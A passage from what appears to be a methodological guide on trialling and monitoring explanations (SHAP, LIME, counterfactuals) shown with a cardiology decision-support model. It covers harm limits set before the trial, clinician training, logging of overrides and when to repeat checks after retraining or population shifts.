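Sometimes the clinic needs an explanation anyway, for example to justify decisions to patients. The trial then has to show that the explanation does no unacceptable harm. Before the trial, the cardiologists set the largest increase in cost and time they would tolerate. Afterwards, the developers check that the confidence interval for the increase stays below that limit. A non-significant difference is not enough, since a small trial can produce one even if the harm is large.

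An explanation that helps only in doubtful cases, or takes too long to read every time, can go behind a button. This display needs its own trial arm, because its effect depends on whether experts open the hidden explanation when the advice is wrong. Even if a method did well in the trial, the screen should say that no reliable explanation is available when the program finds no valid counterfactual for a patient or LIME's fit is below the pass mark.

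### Training and monitoring

Before the trial, the experts should get the same training that later users will get, since otherwise they won't represent those users. The training can start with a briefing on the model's data and clinical basis, which clinicians in the MHRA group asked for, and then cover when not to rely on the model. Practice cases should include some where the advice is wrong but the explanation looks sensible.

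Once the system is live, it should record the model version, the advice, the explanation shown, whether the expert opened the second explanation, her decision and any reason she gives for overriding the advice. These records show whether experts use the explanations, but it is harder to tell whether their decisions were right. If the cardiologist acts on an alert and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false or the treatment may have worked. An independent cardiologist can review a sample of such cases without seeing the advice.

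Monthly figures also vary a lot by chance. If a clinic sees 20 pieces of wrong advice a month and its doctors normally accept a quarter of them, anything from two to nine acceptances is unremarkable. Regular exercises on past cases with known errors give a more reliable estimate, because the developers can choose how many cases with wrong advice to include.

The technical checks need repeating whenever the developers retrain or recalibrate the model, change the alert threshold or update the explanation software. They also need repeating when a laboratory changes its test method or the clinic starts to see different patients, because SHAP's background data and an anchor's precision both depend on the patient population. Rules and counterfactuals in training material need replacing if they no longer match the model.

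Fraud models need more frequent checks because, as Mestre and colleagues note, fraudsters adapt to the detection system and old patterns of feature importance stop applying. The weekly rule extraction in their plan could also give warning of these changes if someone compares each new set of rules with the previous one.

The trial with experts is worth repeating when the explanation's format changes, when a new profession starts to use the system or when the model's error rate moves far from that in the original trial. In the invented example, the explanation that increased errors when the model's error rate was 10% would reduce them at 30%. The trial does not have to be repeated after every update.
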